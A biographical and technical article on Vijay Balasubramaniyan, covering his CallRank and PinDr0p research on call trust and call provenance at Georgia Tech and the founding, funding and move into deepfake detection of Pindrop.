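# Vijay Balasubramaniyan: From Georgia Tech Security Research to Chief Executive of Pindrop

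## Education, early engineering jobs and first research on phone spam

Vijay A. Balasubramaniyan is a computer scientist and the chief executive of Pindrop, an Atlanta company that he co-founded in 2011. Pindrop sells software that detects fraud and AI-generated fakes in voice and video calls, and it grew out of his doctoral research, according to RAISE Summit's *Dr. Vijay Balasubramaniyan*, a speaker biography from 2026. He has spent his career on the problem that people who answer a phone have very little reliable information about who is calling. He began working on it as a graduate student in the mid-2000s, when the worry was telemarketers on internet phones. He is still working on it now that callers can use deepfake voices, which are AI-generated and often imitate a particular person.

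### From Bangalore to Atlanta

Balasubramaniyan earned a Bachelor of Engineering in computer science and engineering from R. V. College of Engineering, Bangalore, in 2002, according to The Official Board's executive directory entry, *Vijay Balasubramaniyan*. He started as a software engineer and then moved to Siemens as a senior software engineer, as he told Gogoi in *How This Man from Bengaluru Set Up a Million-Dollar Company*. There he worked on telephony and led a team that built network management software. Humantic AI's *Vijay Balasubramaniyan*, a profile compiled for salespeople, dates the Siemens job from July 2003 to July 2005.

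It is less clear when Balasubramaniyan worked at Intel. USENIX's *Vijay Balasubramaniyan, CEO and Founder, Pindrop* and Voicebot (2019) both name Intel among his employers without a date, and Humantic AI omits it. Georgia Tech's *Company Profile* lists Intel and Siemens as places where he built network management software, and he contrasts that work with what he did after he "came to Georgia Tech". That would put Intel before 2005, perhaps in the unexplained year between his degree and Siemens. But The Org's *Vijay Balasubramaniyan* groups Intel with Google, where he worked as a doctoral student, and lists Siemens separately under his early career. Humantic AI lists no job for the summer of 2009, so an internship at Intel then is just as possible.

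He reached Atlanta in the summer of 2005, a month before his course began. (Gogoi gives the year as 2015, which his other dates rule out.) At the Georgia Tech Information Security Center, he met its head, Mustaque Ahamad, a professor who had just begun working on internet telephony. Balasubramaniyan recalls offering, based on his experience, to design Ahamad's lab. Ahamad gave him research funding and became his doctoral adviser. Balasubramaniyan earned a master's degree in computer science in 2008 and his doctorate in 2011, according to Georgia Tech's *Raising Money is Sexy, But Pindrop CEO Says Customer Satisfaction Key*.

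He spent several summers in industry. Humantic AI lists him at IBM as a research engineer from May 2006 to August 2007, at Google in the summer of 2008 and at IBM again in the summer of 2010. The first IBM entry more likely covers two summers than one continuous fifteen-month job, because he describes repeated internships there with the researcher Arup Acharya in the acknowledgements of his dissertation. According to The Org, he analysed malicious activity on social platforms during one of his IBM stays.

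### Why a phone call is hard to trust

The dissertation is titled *Effective Identities for Trusted Interactions in Converged Telecommunication Systems*. "Converged" refers to the joining of three kinds of phone network. The public switched telephone network (PSTN) is the traditional landline system and carries calls with almost no loss of sound. Cellular networks carry speech by radio to and from mobile phones. Voice over Internet Protocol (VoIP) sends speech over the internet as data packets. By the 2000s, a call could start on a laptop, cross the internet and a mobile network, and ring on a landline.

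The networks that carry a call change its sound. Each uses a codec, a method of turning speech into data and back, and different codecs discard different details of the voice. VoIP calls also lose some packets, each containing roughly 10 to 30 milliseconds of speech. Callers mostly notice these changes as poor quality, but Balasubramaniyan later found a use for them.

Caller ID gives much less protection than it seems to, because the calling side supplies the displayed number. The system was developed when a few phone companies ran the equipment and could trust one another. VoIP made Caller ID spoofing possible: anyone with the right software could enter a number of their choice, and other networks would pass it on. Georgia Tech gives the example of a wire transfer request that appears to come from Atlanta but really comes from a Skype phone in Nigeria.

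Balasubramaniyan's dissertation is about how a person can tell whether an unknown call is worth answering. He traces his interest in the question to a call he received at 3 a.m. in December 2006, while he was in India for a conference. The caller claimed to be from his American bank and asked for his Social Security number to confirm the purchase of a suit he had just bought. He refused because he couldn't verify that the caller was from the bank, and he never got the suit. Georgia Tech reports that he suddenly knew what his dissertation topic would be.

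Balasubramaniyan was working on the identity of callers before the bank called, though the call may well have sharpened his interest. He and Ahamad had co-written a scheme for securely locating internet phone users, presented at a workshop in April 2006, eight months before the call. The first solution in his dissertation, which he, Ahamad and Park presented in *CallRank* at an email and spam conference in August 2007, dealt with telemarketing rather than bank fraud.

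### CallRank: call length as evidence of trust

CallRank targeted spam over internet telephony, or SPIT. An email filter can read a message before anyone sees it, but a phone filter has no speech to analyse until somebody picks up, and by then the phone has already rung. Holding voice packets back for inspection would also spoil the call. So the filter has to decide at call setup, when the only information available is who the two parties claim to be. Because proving exactly who someone is on the internet is difficult, Balasubramaniyan and colleagues settled for the smaller goal of telling legitimate callers from spammers.

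They started from the observation that ordinary people both make and receive calls, many of them long, while a telemarketer makes a great many short calls and receives hardly any. If people regularly call someone and stay on the line, that person is probably not a spammer.

Suppose Alice calls Bob and they talk for 10 minutes. When they hang up, Alice's phone automatically sends Bob's phone a "call credential", a digitally signed record of who called whom, when and for how long. Bob later calls Charlie and talks for 15 minutes, so Charlie's phone holds a credential from Bob. When Charlie calls Alice for the first time, his phone sends Bob's credential with the connection request. Because Alice's phone has a record of her call to Bob, it lets Charlie through.

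The credential must be recent, and the call behind it must be longer than a threshold, which the researchers set at the average length of the user's own calls. Alice's average is 10 minutes, so Bob's 15-minute call with Charlie is long enough. Only one intermediary is allowed, so Charlie cannot pass Bob's credential on to a friend of his own.

Many honest callers share no contact with the person they are calling. For them CallRank falls back on a general reputation score, computed with Eigentrust, an algorithm that other researchers had designed for peer-to-peer networks. It resembles PageRank, the method Google used to rank web pages. Each user in effect votes for the people he calls, in proportion to the time he spends talking to them, and the votes of well-regarded users count for more. The share of user *i*'s vote that goes to user *j* is

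r(i, j) = (total length of calls from i to j) / (total length of all calls from i).

An example network has three callers: Alice, Bob and a telemarketer named Dave. Alice spends 57 minutes on calls to Bob and 3 minutes calling Dave back by mistake. Bob calls only Alice. Dave calls both of them and spends the same short time on each.

| Caller | Share to Alice | Share to Bob | Share to Dave |
|---|---|---|---|
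| Alice | – | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Bob | 1.00 | – | 0 |
| Dave | 0.50 | 0.50 | – |

Each person starts with a third of the total reputation and distributes it according to their row. After one round, Alice has 50%, Bob 48.3% and Dave 1.7%. They redistribute the new amounts in the same way until the shares settle at about 49.4% for Alice, 48.1% for Bob and 2.5% for Dave. Reputation comes only from receiving calls, so Dave would gain nothing by making more of them, and he would have ended with zero if Alice had not called him back.

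The server that handles the recipient's calls calculates the caller's score, because it already records call lengths for billing. It attaches the score to the incoming request, and the recipient's phone accepts or rejects the call by comparing the score with a threshold. A spammer who sets up his own server therefore cannot give himself a good score. Creating new identities, the usual way to evade a blacklist, does not help much either, because a new identity starts with no contacts or reputation.

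An honest newcomer starts in the same position. The researchers suggested letting a rejected caller try again by solving an audio puzzle or answering a personal question, such as what the recipient's nickname was at school, but they did not test this.

### What the simulation showed

Balasubramaniyan and colleagues tested CallRank only in simulation, because privacy concerns made real call logs hard to get and internet phone spam was still too rare to study. They simulated 600 users on three servers and gave 1% of the users a high reputation from the start. Spammers had their best chance on a user's first day, when the phone accepted every call to collect credentials.

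With spammers at 1%, 10% and 20% of the population, the share of spam calls that got through reached 1%, 10% and 22% respectively. It then fell quickly, and no new spam got through in any of the runs after four and a half simulated days. The paper's headline figure, a 10% miss rate "even in the presence of a significant fraction of spammers", matches the middle run but is less than half the rate at the highest level of spam. Calls from spammers who joined after the network had settled were also rejected.

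CallRank wrongly rejected very few legitimate calls when all the users joined at once. In one run it rejected three, or 0.02%. But people join a phone network gradually, and when the researchers spread the arrivals over ten days, the rate rose to 3% before it declined. They also tracked one honest newcomer to a network of 1,000 users. Half of the users would accept his calls after three and a half days, but acceptance levelled off at 70%. The other 30%, who had the best reputations, would not accept them. The researchers saw this as a benefit because it makes such people very hard to spam, but it also prevents honest strangers from reaching them.

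A larger problem is that the simulated spammers behaved as the theory predicts. They called as many people as they could, while the legitimate users talked with one another. The results show that CallRank can use this difference in calling habits when it exists, but a synthetic workload cannot establish whether real calls divide so cleanly.

### Objections from the internet phone community

Computerworld's *Beyond Spam* briefly covered CallRank. Balasubramaniyan got a more useful response when he posted the paper to a VoIP security mailing list in November 2007, inviting "Bouquets and Brickbats". Hannes Tschofenig, an engineer working on spam prevention for internet calls, forwarded the paper to a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards.

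Henning Schulzrinne of Columbia University, a co-author of the protocol that CallRank used to set up calls, criticized the premise about calling habits the same day. *VoIP Spam paper* (Schulzrinne, 2007) points out that many legitimate callers only make outgoing calls, such as automatic reminders about dentist's appointments and warnings of a forest fire or an armed student. The CallRank paper acknowledges this problem for banks and emergency services, and proposes giving them a high reputation by hand. That is manageable for fire departments, but it is hard to see who would do it for every dentist.

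Tschofenig had doubts about deployment and privacy. He assumed that the caller's phone company would have to supply the calling history. If so, the method would fail until many companies took part, and a spammer posing as a phone company could lie. Balasubramaniyan, writing as Vijay Arvind in *VoIP Spam paper* (2007), replied that the recipient's company builds the scores from what its own customers have done, without any input from the caller's company. This answers the concern about trust well, but it leaves each company with information only about outsiders who have dealt with its customers. Tschofenig (2008) replied in *VoIP Spam paper* that the caller's company would surely know more about the caller, and that callers who hide their identity for privacy could never earn a reputation.

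Arvind conceded that the paper had a problem with the privacy of the credentials themselves, and wrote that the group had found a way to deal with it.

### Proving a shared contact without naming it

In the example of Alice, Bob and Charlie, Charlie has to show Alice a signed record that Bob called him on a certain day for 15 minutes before he can reach her. Bob may not want Alice to know that. If the first credential does not work, Charlie's phone keeps offering others, so Alice's phone can end up with much of the list of people who call Charlie.

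In the dissertation Balasubramaniyan replaced the readable record with a token. Two phones can use tokens to establish that their owners have a contact in common without revealing who the contact is. Alice learns that somebody she knows also knows Charlie, which is all she needs to decide whether to pick up. (If Bob is the only person she ever talks to, she can presumably work it out.)

Hiding the contact's name does not by itself stop a patient spammer, who behaves like an ordinary user first and starts spamming later. The CallRank paper had raised this tactic but played it down, on the grounds that a spammer would struggle to get well-connected people to talk to him regularly. That argument is plausible, but Balasubramaniyan and colleagues reported no simulation of such spammers to support it.

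Both schemes also need a way to send evidence with the call. A VoIP phone can attach a credential to its request to connect, but an ordinary landline can't, and a call may pass through several networks before it reaches the recipient. Only the audio passes through all of them, Balasubramaniyan told Georgia Tech. His third scheme, PinDr0p, used that audio.

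## How the PinDr0p research identified the source of a call

PinDr0p infers where a phone call came from by analysing the sound that reaches the listener. Balasubramaniyan, Poonawalla and colleagues (2010) presented the method in *PinDr0p* at a computer security conference in Chicago in October 2010. Ahamad was again a co-author, along with Michael T. Hunter and Patrick Traynor, an assistant professor of computer science at Georgia Tech. According to Georgia Tech (2010), the group coined the term "call provenance" for the source of a call and the path it took through networks.

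The method identifies a call's source from the damage that codecs and packet loss do to the audio in transit. Networks cannot separate this damage from the voice, so each passes it on to the next. Faking a number does not prevent the damage, because the audio still has to travel through real equipment.

The researchers ignored the speaker's voice because it can change between calls from the same source. A bank, for example, has many employees who call customers.

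### Following one call

Suppose someone uses Skype to call a landline. The software cuts the speech into short pieces, compresses them with a codec called G.729 and sends them over the internet, where some are lost. At the gateway to the telephone network, equipment decodes the pieces that arrived and re-encodes the audio with G.711, the landline codec. Because G.711 reproduces sound closely, the audio that reaches the landline still contains traces of the G.729 compression and the gaps left by the lost pieces.

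PinDr0p first looks for the gaps. A phone network samples speech 8,000 times a second, so 10 milliseconds of sound is 80 samples. The loudness of such a short stretch is its short-time energy:

E(n) = Σ y(m)² · w(n − m), summed over all samples m.

Here y(m) is the value of sample m, and w is a window that gives weight to only 80 neighbouring samples. Sliding the window along the recording gives a curve of the energy over time.

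Speech usually fades in and out, but when a packet is missing, the energy drops abruptly, stays at a low level for as long as the packet would have lasted, and then rises abruptly. PinDr0p detects this whole pattern, which makes it less likely to classify an ordinary pause as a lost packet. It misses packets lost while the caller is silent, since there is hardly any energy to drop.

The length of the floor left by lost packets is a clue to the codec. Among internet codecs, G.729 encodes 10 milliseconds of speech at a time, Speex encodes 20 and iLBC commonly encodes 30. A floor of 80 samples (10 milliseconds) suggests G.729, and one of 240 samples (30 milliseconds) suggests iLBC. A single gap is weak evidence, because three G.729 packets lost in a row leave the same gap as one lost iLBC packet. The codec is much easier to identify when a call has many short gaps.

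Many internet phones conceal a lost packet by filling the gap with sound derived from the packet before it, so the voice seems continuous and the energy doesn't drop as it would during silence. This filler resembles the preceding packet more than new speech would, so PinDr0p measures the correlation between successive packets, which is near 1 if two waveforms have the same shape and near 0 if they are unrelated. An unusually high correlation is a sign of a concealed loss. This evidence is presumably weaker than a clean gap, because a long, steady vowel also repeats itself.

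The landline part of a call loses almost none of the audio, so PinDr0p has to recognise it by its noise. G.711, the landline codec, rounds every sample to one of 256 levels, which lie close together for quiet sounds and far apart for loud ones. Its rounding error therefore rises and falls with the voice. The cellular codec GSM Full Rate instead sends a compact description of the speech, from which the other end rebuilds an approximation. The rebuilt speech is less crisp, which helps to separate a cellular call from a landline one.

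PinDr0p also uses P.563, an international standard for estimating, on a scale from 1 to 5, how good a call would sound to a listener. P.563 needs only the received sound, which is what "single-ended" means in the paper's full title. Many other quality tests compare that sound with a clean original, but PinDr0p could hardly use them because the person who answers a call never has the original.

### From measurements to a source

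These measurements go to a multi-label classifier, a program that learns from examples and can give one item several labels. It can correctly label the Skype call as both G.729 and G.711, whereas an ordinary classifier would have to choose one.

The list of codecs shows what kind of path a call took, but many Skype calls to landlines would produce the same list. To tell these calls apart, PinDr0p combines the codecs with the amount of packet loss, the noise and the quality score to form a provenance fingerprint, the set of measured sound features that identifies one call source. Someone whose calls cross a congested link will have a different fingerprint from someone with a good connection, even if both use Skype. The patent record *Systems and Methods for Detecting Call Provenance from Call Audio* describes the same arrangement, with one unit to measure the networks, one to label the codecs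 and one to combine the results.

PinDr0p can recognize a source only if somebody has already recorded and labeled at least one call from it, for instance as a call from a particular bank. It can then judge whether a later call's fingerprint matches. It cannot tell from the sound alone that an unfamiliar caller is a bank.

### The tests

The researchers first tested PinDr0p on simulated networks. They passed speech through codecs and removed packets to produce 4,940 samples of 15 seconds each, more than 20 hours of audio in total. Each sample had crossed up to three networks, which PinDr0p identified with 91.6% accuracy. The researchers knew exactly which codecs they had applied, so they could check the results more easily than for ordinary calls, whose routes phone companies do not disclose.

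For the second test, the researchers collected 10 live calls from each of 16 locations, including places in Australia, India, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and France. They used 80 of the 160 calls as the test set and tried to match each one to its source. Georgia Tech gives the accuracy for different numbers of labelled calls, from which the number of errors can be calculated.

| Labelled calls per source | Accuracy | Errors in 80 test calls |
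|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 8 |
| 2 | 96.25% | 3 |
| 3 | 97.5% | 2 |
| 5 | 100% | 0 |

(The text of the dissertation mentions 10 errors in the first case, which does not fit the percentage.)

Guessing at random would have been right about 6% of the time, so 90% accuracy from a single labelled call is a strong result. The 100% result is less informative than it looks, because it is only two calls out of 80 better than 97.5%, and a system that gets one call in thirty wrong would still identify all 80 correctly about 7% of the time. Georgia Tech nevertheless told the press that with five labelled calls the researchers could identify future calls from a source "100 percent of the time".

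The 16 sources differed in type as well as location, and included landlines, mobile phones and internet services such as Skype and Vonage. It is easier to tell a mobile phone in one country from a Skype account in another than to tell apart two Skype accounts in the same city. The test shows that PinDr0p could recognise particular combinations of phone, network and place, but it is harder to say how much the place itself contributed.

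### Guessing the country

Balasubramaniyan said in 2010 that call provenance "doesn't translate into an individual's name or a precise IP address". Georgia Tech reported that he, Ahamad and Traynor were already working on a way to find a call's geographic origin. His dissertation includes the result under the title *London Calling*.

*London Calling* estimates the country a call came from. Calls from one country tend to leave it by the same few international routes, so the distortions from those routes can roughly indicate a call's origin. The method identified the correct country for 630 of 751 calls, or 83.9%. With that many calls, the margin of error from chance alone is less than three percentage points either way, so this figure is more precise than any from the 16-source test.

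Some of the 121 errors were confusions between countries that share undersea cables, which suggests that the method had picked up real properties of the route and not some accident of the recordings. These errors also show a weakness of the method, since calls from two neighbouring countries that travel most of the way through the same cable may sound too similar to tell apart. The method would probably also misidentify the source if a caller first sent the call over the internet to a server in another country.

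An error rate of 16% matters a great deal when fraud is rare. If a bank receives 10,000 calls, 10 of them fraudulent, and the method errs equally often on honest customers, it will place about 1,600 honest customers in the wrong country. A mismatch could reasonably prompt an extra security question, but it would be a poor reason to refuse service.

### Limits of the method

Unlike CallRank, PinDr0p cannot stop an unwanted call before the phone rings, because it needs about 15 seconds of sound after someone answers. By then, a person at home has already been interrupted. The delay matters much less in a contact centre, the department that answers a company's customer calls, because the employee will be talking for several minutes anyway and money is transferred only at the end.

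The live test was also easier than normal use because every call came from one of 16 known sources, and PinDr0p only had to pick the best match. Most calls to a real user will come from sources that nobody has recorded, so the correct answer will be "none of these". A method that does very well on the easier task could still match many of these calls to a known source, and the published accuracy figures do not measure how often that would happen.

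Traynor argued that callers could not get around PinDr0p because it relies on things outside their control. "There's no way for a caller to reduce packet loss," he told Georgia Tech. Taken literally, this is too strong, because a caller can often reduce it by moving from poor Wi-Fi to a wired connection. He can also add losses by discarding some of his own packets, or change to another phone service. Traynor's argument is stronger for impersonation than for evasion. A known fraudster who wants to avoid recognition only has to make his calls sound different from before, while one who wants to pass for a bank has to reproduce the bank's particular mixture of codecs, losses and noise, even though the networks between him and the victim will add damage of their own. PinDr0p should therefore be better at confirming a familiar caller than at catching a blacklisted one, although the researchers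 did not test it on callers who were trying to deceive it.

The experiments covered codecs in common use around 2010, but not newer ones such as Opus, which Zoom and Facebook Messenger use. Opus can include a copy of earlier sound in later packets so that the receiver can restore what went missing, which removes some of the gaps that PinDr0p depends on. Newer codecs may well leave other traces, but someone would have to find and measure them. Pindrop's *Phoneprinting™ Technology* describes a second-generation product that analyses more than 1,300 audio features and determines a call's device type, location and carrier. The company is describing a different system that it sells, so its claims are not a test of the 2010 method.

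PinDr0p was not designed to tell whether a voice is synthetic. A recording of a real person and an AI imitation would pick up much the same damage if sent from the same phone over the same route. *PinDr0p* treats the marks of a codec as evidence, but *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (2026) describes codecs as an obstacle because they distort or erase the subtle cues that detectors of fake speech rely on. An unexpected route can still be a reason to distrust a call, whether the voice is real or synthetic.

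### Later work on call provenance

Other researchers have used sound to detect calls rerouted through a SIMbox, a device that takes calls from the internet and places them on a mobile network, usually to make international calls look local and avoid the higher charges. *Bypass Fraud Detection* (2017) describes a system that analyzes the audio arriving at a mobile phone tower and distinguishes the errors of ordinary mobile transmission from the distortions of an internet call. The system detected 87% of real SIMbox calls from 30 seconds of audio, with no false alarms. Its task is narrower than PinDr0p's, since it only has to detect whether a call crossed the internet when it shouldn't have, but the result supports the idea that a call's sound can show that its apparent origin is false.

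In *VoIPLoc*, Nagaraja and Shah (2021) went further and tried to identify the room in which a caller was speaking. A microphone picks up the voice directly and then, slightly later, overlapping echoes from the walls, furniture and other surfaces. The echoes depend on the room, so they can serve as its fingerprint.

The difficulty is that the echoes of one syllable overlap with the next syllable. VoIPLoc separates them mathematically, by breaking the recording into a small number of recurring sound patterns and removing those that belong to the direct voice. It then compares the strength of the echoes with the strength of the voice. For each frequency band j, the fingerprint value is

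p(j) = Σ R(i, j) / D(i, j), summed over the speech segments i,

where R is the strength of the echoes and D the strength of the direct voice. Dividing by D prevents a loud speaker from producing a different fingerprint than a quiet one. Ten small classifiers for each room then vote on whether the fingerprint matches.

Nagaraja and Shah tested VoIPLoc in 79 rooms of a university computer science department. The rooms were the same shape and size and differed only in their contents, such as desks, books and monitors. Sixteen volunteers spoke from nine positions in each room, over a connection from Britain to California. The calls went through Tor, a network that hides a user's internet address by relaying traffic through a series of other computers. Without compression, VoIPLoc identified the room 87% of the time. With the Opus codec, it did so 85% of the time at high data rates but only 50%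 at the lowest rate they report. With Skype's SILK codec, the figures were 82% and 38% in the corresponding conditions.

Nagaraja and Shah point out that Tor is a serious problem for PinDr0p because it changes the call's path, which PinDr0p uses for its fingerprint. VoIPLoc relies on the echoes in a room, which stay the same whatever path the call takes, but it is vulnerable to packet loss. When the researchers discarded 30% of the packets, detection fell to 45% with Opus and 33% with SILK. PinDr0p uses packet loss as evidence, which is a good argument for the researchers' proposal to combine path, equipment and room in a single fingerprint.

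VoIPLoc's performance also depends on conditions inside the room. In a separate set of 18 meeting rooms, detection was above 85% when the rooms were less than half full and a little over 70% when every seat was taken. It dropped to 50% when people crowded round the speaker and blocked 40% of the surrounding space. Accuracy was at most 30% for utterances shorter than a second, compared with more than 78% for those longer than 3.8 seconds.

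VoIPLoc's most useful addition to the PinDr0p experiments is a test with unknown sources. Nagaraja and Shah generated sound for 404,058 simulated rooms and left some of them out of the labelled examples. Even with about 95% of the rooms unlabelled, the system detected roughly 84% of the known ones through the Opus codec, with 26 false matches per 100,000. Elsewhere in the paper, they say more cautiously that performance suffers once unknown rooms exceed 85%. The simulated rooms also had no background noise. The result makes it plausible that a fingerprint method can handle unknown sources, but the test used room echoes, so its result cannot be applied to network paths.

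Nagaraja and Shah describe VoIPLoc mainly as an attack. Their examples include a dissident giving a phone interview and a journalist who needs to keep a location secret. Either might use Tor, but the room's echo could still reveal their location. The attacker must already have a recording from that room to compare, and the method sends no signal that the speaker could notice. Balasubramaniyan and colleagues had developed call provenance for people who want to know who is calling them, but the same kind of analysis can expose a caller with good reasons to stay hidden.

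## Founding Pindrop and leading its growth

The inventors of PinDr0p began seeking patent protection before the public heard of it. They filed a provisional application on 29 June 2010, about three months before the Chicago talk, according to *Systems and Methods for Detecting Call Provenance from Call Audio*. This reserved an early filing date and gave them a year to file a full application, which they did exactly a year later.

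In September 2010, Balasubramaniyan and Ahamad started a project called Telineage at VentureLab, a Georgia Tech programme that helps researchers turn their work into businesses. According to Georgia Tech, the talk in October brought a wave of press coverage, and banks began to get in touch. Balasubramaniyan then spoke by invitation at a large financial services conference, and he recalled that the response convinced him the research could become a product. The dates suggest that he and Ahamad were already exploring a business before the banks contacted them, so the banks' interest probably did more to confirm the idea than to inspire it.

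Telineage later became Pindrop Security, according to Inknowvation, a directory of companies with US research grants. The new name refers to the tiny pieces of sound that drop out of a call when packets go missing.

Pindrop's *Bringing trust back to the conversation* says that Balasubramaniyan founded the company in 2011 after a bank unexpectedly declined his credit card during a purchase abroad. The purchase was presumably the suit he tried to buy in India in 2006. The declined card may explain why the problem mattered to him, but more than four years of research came between the purchase and the company's founding.

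### Patents, licence and early support

The US patent office granted a first patent on call provenance in May 2015 and a second in December 2016. Both list Balasubramaniyan, Ahamad, Traynor, Hunter and Poonawalla as inventors and the Georgia Tech Research Corporation as owner. Pindrop obtained a licence to use the invention. In 2015 Pindrop announced that it had been awarded a patent for "phoneprinting", its commercial name for the technique. If this was the May 2015 patent, Georgia Tech owned it and Pindrop licensed it.

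The second patent covers a way to detect fraudulent call forwarding, which Caller ID cannot reveal. If a fraudster persuades a bank's customer to forward all calls to him, the bank will reach him when it phones the customer to confirm a transfer. The patented method compares the sound of the call with a fingerprint from earlier calls to that number and warns the bank if a different phone seems to have answered.

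The US National Science Foundation supported Pindrop through its small-business programme. Georgia Tech reported a first grant of $150,000 for research on making phone calls more trustworthy without inconveniencing users. A second grant, of $675,000, followed in 2013 for a "robust Caller-ID alternative", according to Inknowvation. The grants totalled $825,000, nearly as much as the company's first round of private investment, and Pindrop gave up no shares for them.

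Pindrop also received seed money from the Georgia Research Alliance, which funds university spin-outs, and help from two Georgia Tech programmes for young companies, Flashpoint and the Advanced Technology Development Center (ATDC). Balasubramaniyan said that large banks expect impressive offices and conference rooms, and ATDC let the start-up seem bigger than it was.

### Founders and titles

Paul Judge, who had a doctorate from Georgia Tech and had already started other companies, brought the business experience and became Pindrop's chairman. The website of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) describes Balasubramaniyan and Judge as founding the company together in 2011. Georgia Tech's profile also names only these two.

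Other accounts also name the professors, Ahamad and Traynor, as co-founders. FinSMEs, a financial news site, listed them with Balasubramaniyan and Judge in 2012, and SecurityWeek's *Security Firm Raises $11 Million To Help Combat Bank Phone Fraud* included both in 2013. Pindrop now recognises Ahamad as co-founder and chief scientist but leaves Traynor out. Ahamad has a good claim to be called a co-founder, since he worked on Telineage before Judge joined. Traynor's role in the company is less clear, though he helped to invent the technology.

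Balasubramaniyan may not have been chief executive at the start. *Friday May 27* (angishields, 2011), a notice for a business radio programme, introduced him as co-founder and chief technology officer. FinSMEs called him chief executive in its 2012 report on the first investment round. Either he became chief executive between late May 2011 and spring 2012, or he already held both positions and the notice gave only one. He certainly held both later, since Georgia Tech's profile calls him "CEO, CTO and Founder" and he still used both titles in 2018. Neeraj Gupta is now chief technology officer.

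### Raising the money

| Date | Amount | Lead investor or lender | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2012 | $1 million | No lead named; Andreessen Horowitz took part | Finding customers and developing the product |
| June 2013 | $11 million | Andreessen Horowitz and Citi Ventures | Engineering, operations, sales and marketing in the US, Canada and Europe |
| February 2015 | $35 million | Institutional Venture Partners | Expansion into Europe, Latin America and Asia-Pacific |
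| January 2016 | $75 million | Google Capital | Expansion abroad, especially in the UK |
| December 2018 | $90 million | Vitruvian Partners | Growth in Europe and security for voice-controlled devices |
| July 2024 | $100 million (debt) | Hercules Capital | Deepfake detection |

Investors bought shares in the first five rounds, which total $212 million. SecurityWeek's *Pindrop Security Raises $100 Million to Expand Deepfake Detection Technology* puts the total equity at $218.3 million. Smaller, unannounced investments might account for the difference. Neither total includes the loan from Hercules.

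The early investors also gained influence over the company through board seats. Scott Weiss of Andreessen Horowitz joined in 2013, according to Finovate's *Pindrop Security Raises $11 Million Led by Andreessen Horowitz and Citi Ventures*. Somesh Dash of Institutional Venture Partners followed two years later. By then Pindrop was working with several of the largest US banks and retailers, but the only customer Balasubramaniyan would name to Clancy for *Pindrop Security snags $35 million to fight call-center fraud* (2015) was the broker eTrade.

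Google Capital had a broader interest in sound. Its partner Gene Frantz called voice "a very significant area for Google" in an interview for *Google Capital Leads $75 Million Investment in Phone Fraud Startup* (Hackett, 2016). Balasubramaniyan wanted Google's engineering expertise and international contacts as well as its money. He estimated the market for preventing voice fraud at $20 billion, though Pindrop already had competitors such as the speech software company Nuance.

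By 2018 he was looking beyond phone calls. Fortune (2018) predicted that people would soon use their voices to operate doors, offices and cars, and Balasubramaniyan told the magazine that protecting the voice would then matter more. The investment arm of Allegion, which makes security products, joined Pindrop's funding round that year, and Pindrop planned to use Allegion's experience with connected devices. Voice-controlled locks and cars do not seem to have become a large part of the business. When he described the company in 2026, he talked about authenticating callers and detecting deepfakes.

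### From phoneprints to deepfake detection

Pindrop's first customers wanted to stop people who phoned contact centres pretending to be someone else. Dark Reading's *Pindrop Security collects $11M in funding to build out next-gen solution* describes how this would work in 2013. About 18 seconds into a call, the software would identify the caller as a fraudster and show the names and numbers he had used before, so the contact centre could block the transaction. Clancy describes another response, in which the company passes a suspicious call to specially trained staff without alerting the caller.

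The commercial phoneprint drew on 147 audio features, and Pindrop now claims more than 1,300 for its second-generation product. The larger number does not by itself mean much higher accuracy, since many features may carry the same information. Phoneprinting had an advantage over the existing blacklists of fraudsters' numbers and voices, which could only catch repeat offenders. A bank can suspect fraud on a fraudster's first call if the sound of the call does not fit the displayed number.

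The original research was designed to ignore the speaker's voice. Pindrop later added voice biometrics, which check who is speaking by comparing a voice with a stored sample. Pindrop's *Restoring trust in every real-time digital communication* links this step to the $35 million round and says that the first aim was to recognise repeat fraudsters. The two methods complement each other because a fraudster who buys a new phone changes his phoneprint but keeps his voice, and imitating a customer's voice does not hide where the call comes from. Pindrop then began analysing callers' behaviour to detect bots.

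Deepfake voices weaken voice biometrics because software can imitate the voice the system is checking for. Pindrop responded with a test of whether a human could have produced the sound. Balasubramaniyan told SecurityWeek that each of the 8,000 samples in a second of phone audio gives a machine generating speech a chance to make a mistake.

He gave the example of sounds such as "f" and "s", which depend on how air passes the tongue and teeth and which synthetic speech often gets slightly wrong. His second example was timing. A speaker's mouth is wide open at the end of "hello" and needs a certain amount of time to close for the "P" of "Paul". A speech generator has no mouth, so it may make the change too quickly. One fake seemed normal to listeners, but only a person with a neck 12 feet long could have produced the sound, so Pindrop's staff nicknamed it "giraffe man".

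Balasubramaniyan's dissertation dealt with a different problem, call provenance, which uses the damage that a network does to speech. Deepfake detection looks for flaws that are in the speech before it enters the network. Pindrop has since extended its checks to video meetings and job interviews. A check at the start of a call cannot catch a person who hands over to a machine halfway through, and in October 2026 *Deepfakes, social engineering push identity checks into live conversations* (McConvey, 2026) included Pindrop among companies adding continuous detection of fraud and agents.

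### Revenue, acquisitions and a delayed listing

Pindrop is privately owned, so most figures for its size come from the company or its chief executive. In 2018 it reported that revenue had grown an average of 137% a year for three years, according to Biometric Update's *Pindrop raises $90M to support voice biometrics expansion into Europe*. That is roughly a thirteenfold increase, which is much easier to achieve from a small base. The company counted eight of the ten largest US banks and five of the seven largest insurers among its customers. It now claims 14 of the top 20 financial institutions as customers, but the categories differ too much to show whether its market share has grown.

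In April 2025, Pindrop announced that it had passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its active subscriptions. Biometric Update's *Pindrop surpasses $100M in annual recurring revenue, kicks off BU podcast* repeats praise for the company from Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz and John Chambers, the former head of Cisco. Both had an interest in Pindrop's success, since Casado's firm had invested in it and Chambers was an investor and board member.

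In a 2026 interview with Mergermarket, a news service about company deals, Balasubramaniyan put Pindrop's revenue at "well north of USD 100m" and said the company had generated more cash than it spent since 2025 (ION Analytics, *Pindrop could step up acquisitions in agentic security*). It had more than 300 employees, compared with 160 in 2015. He said deepfake detection had brought in more business in its first 18 months than the original product had in five years. The comparison slightly favors deepfake detection, because Pindrop had to sell the original product without an established name or a list of large customers.

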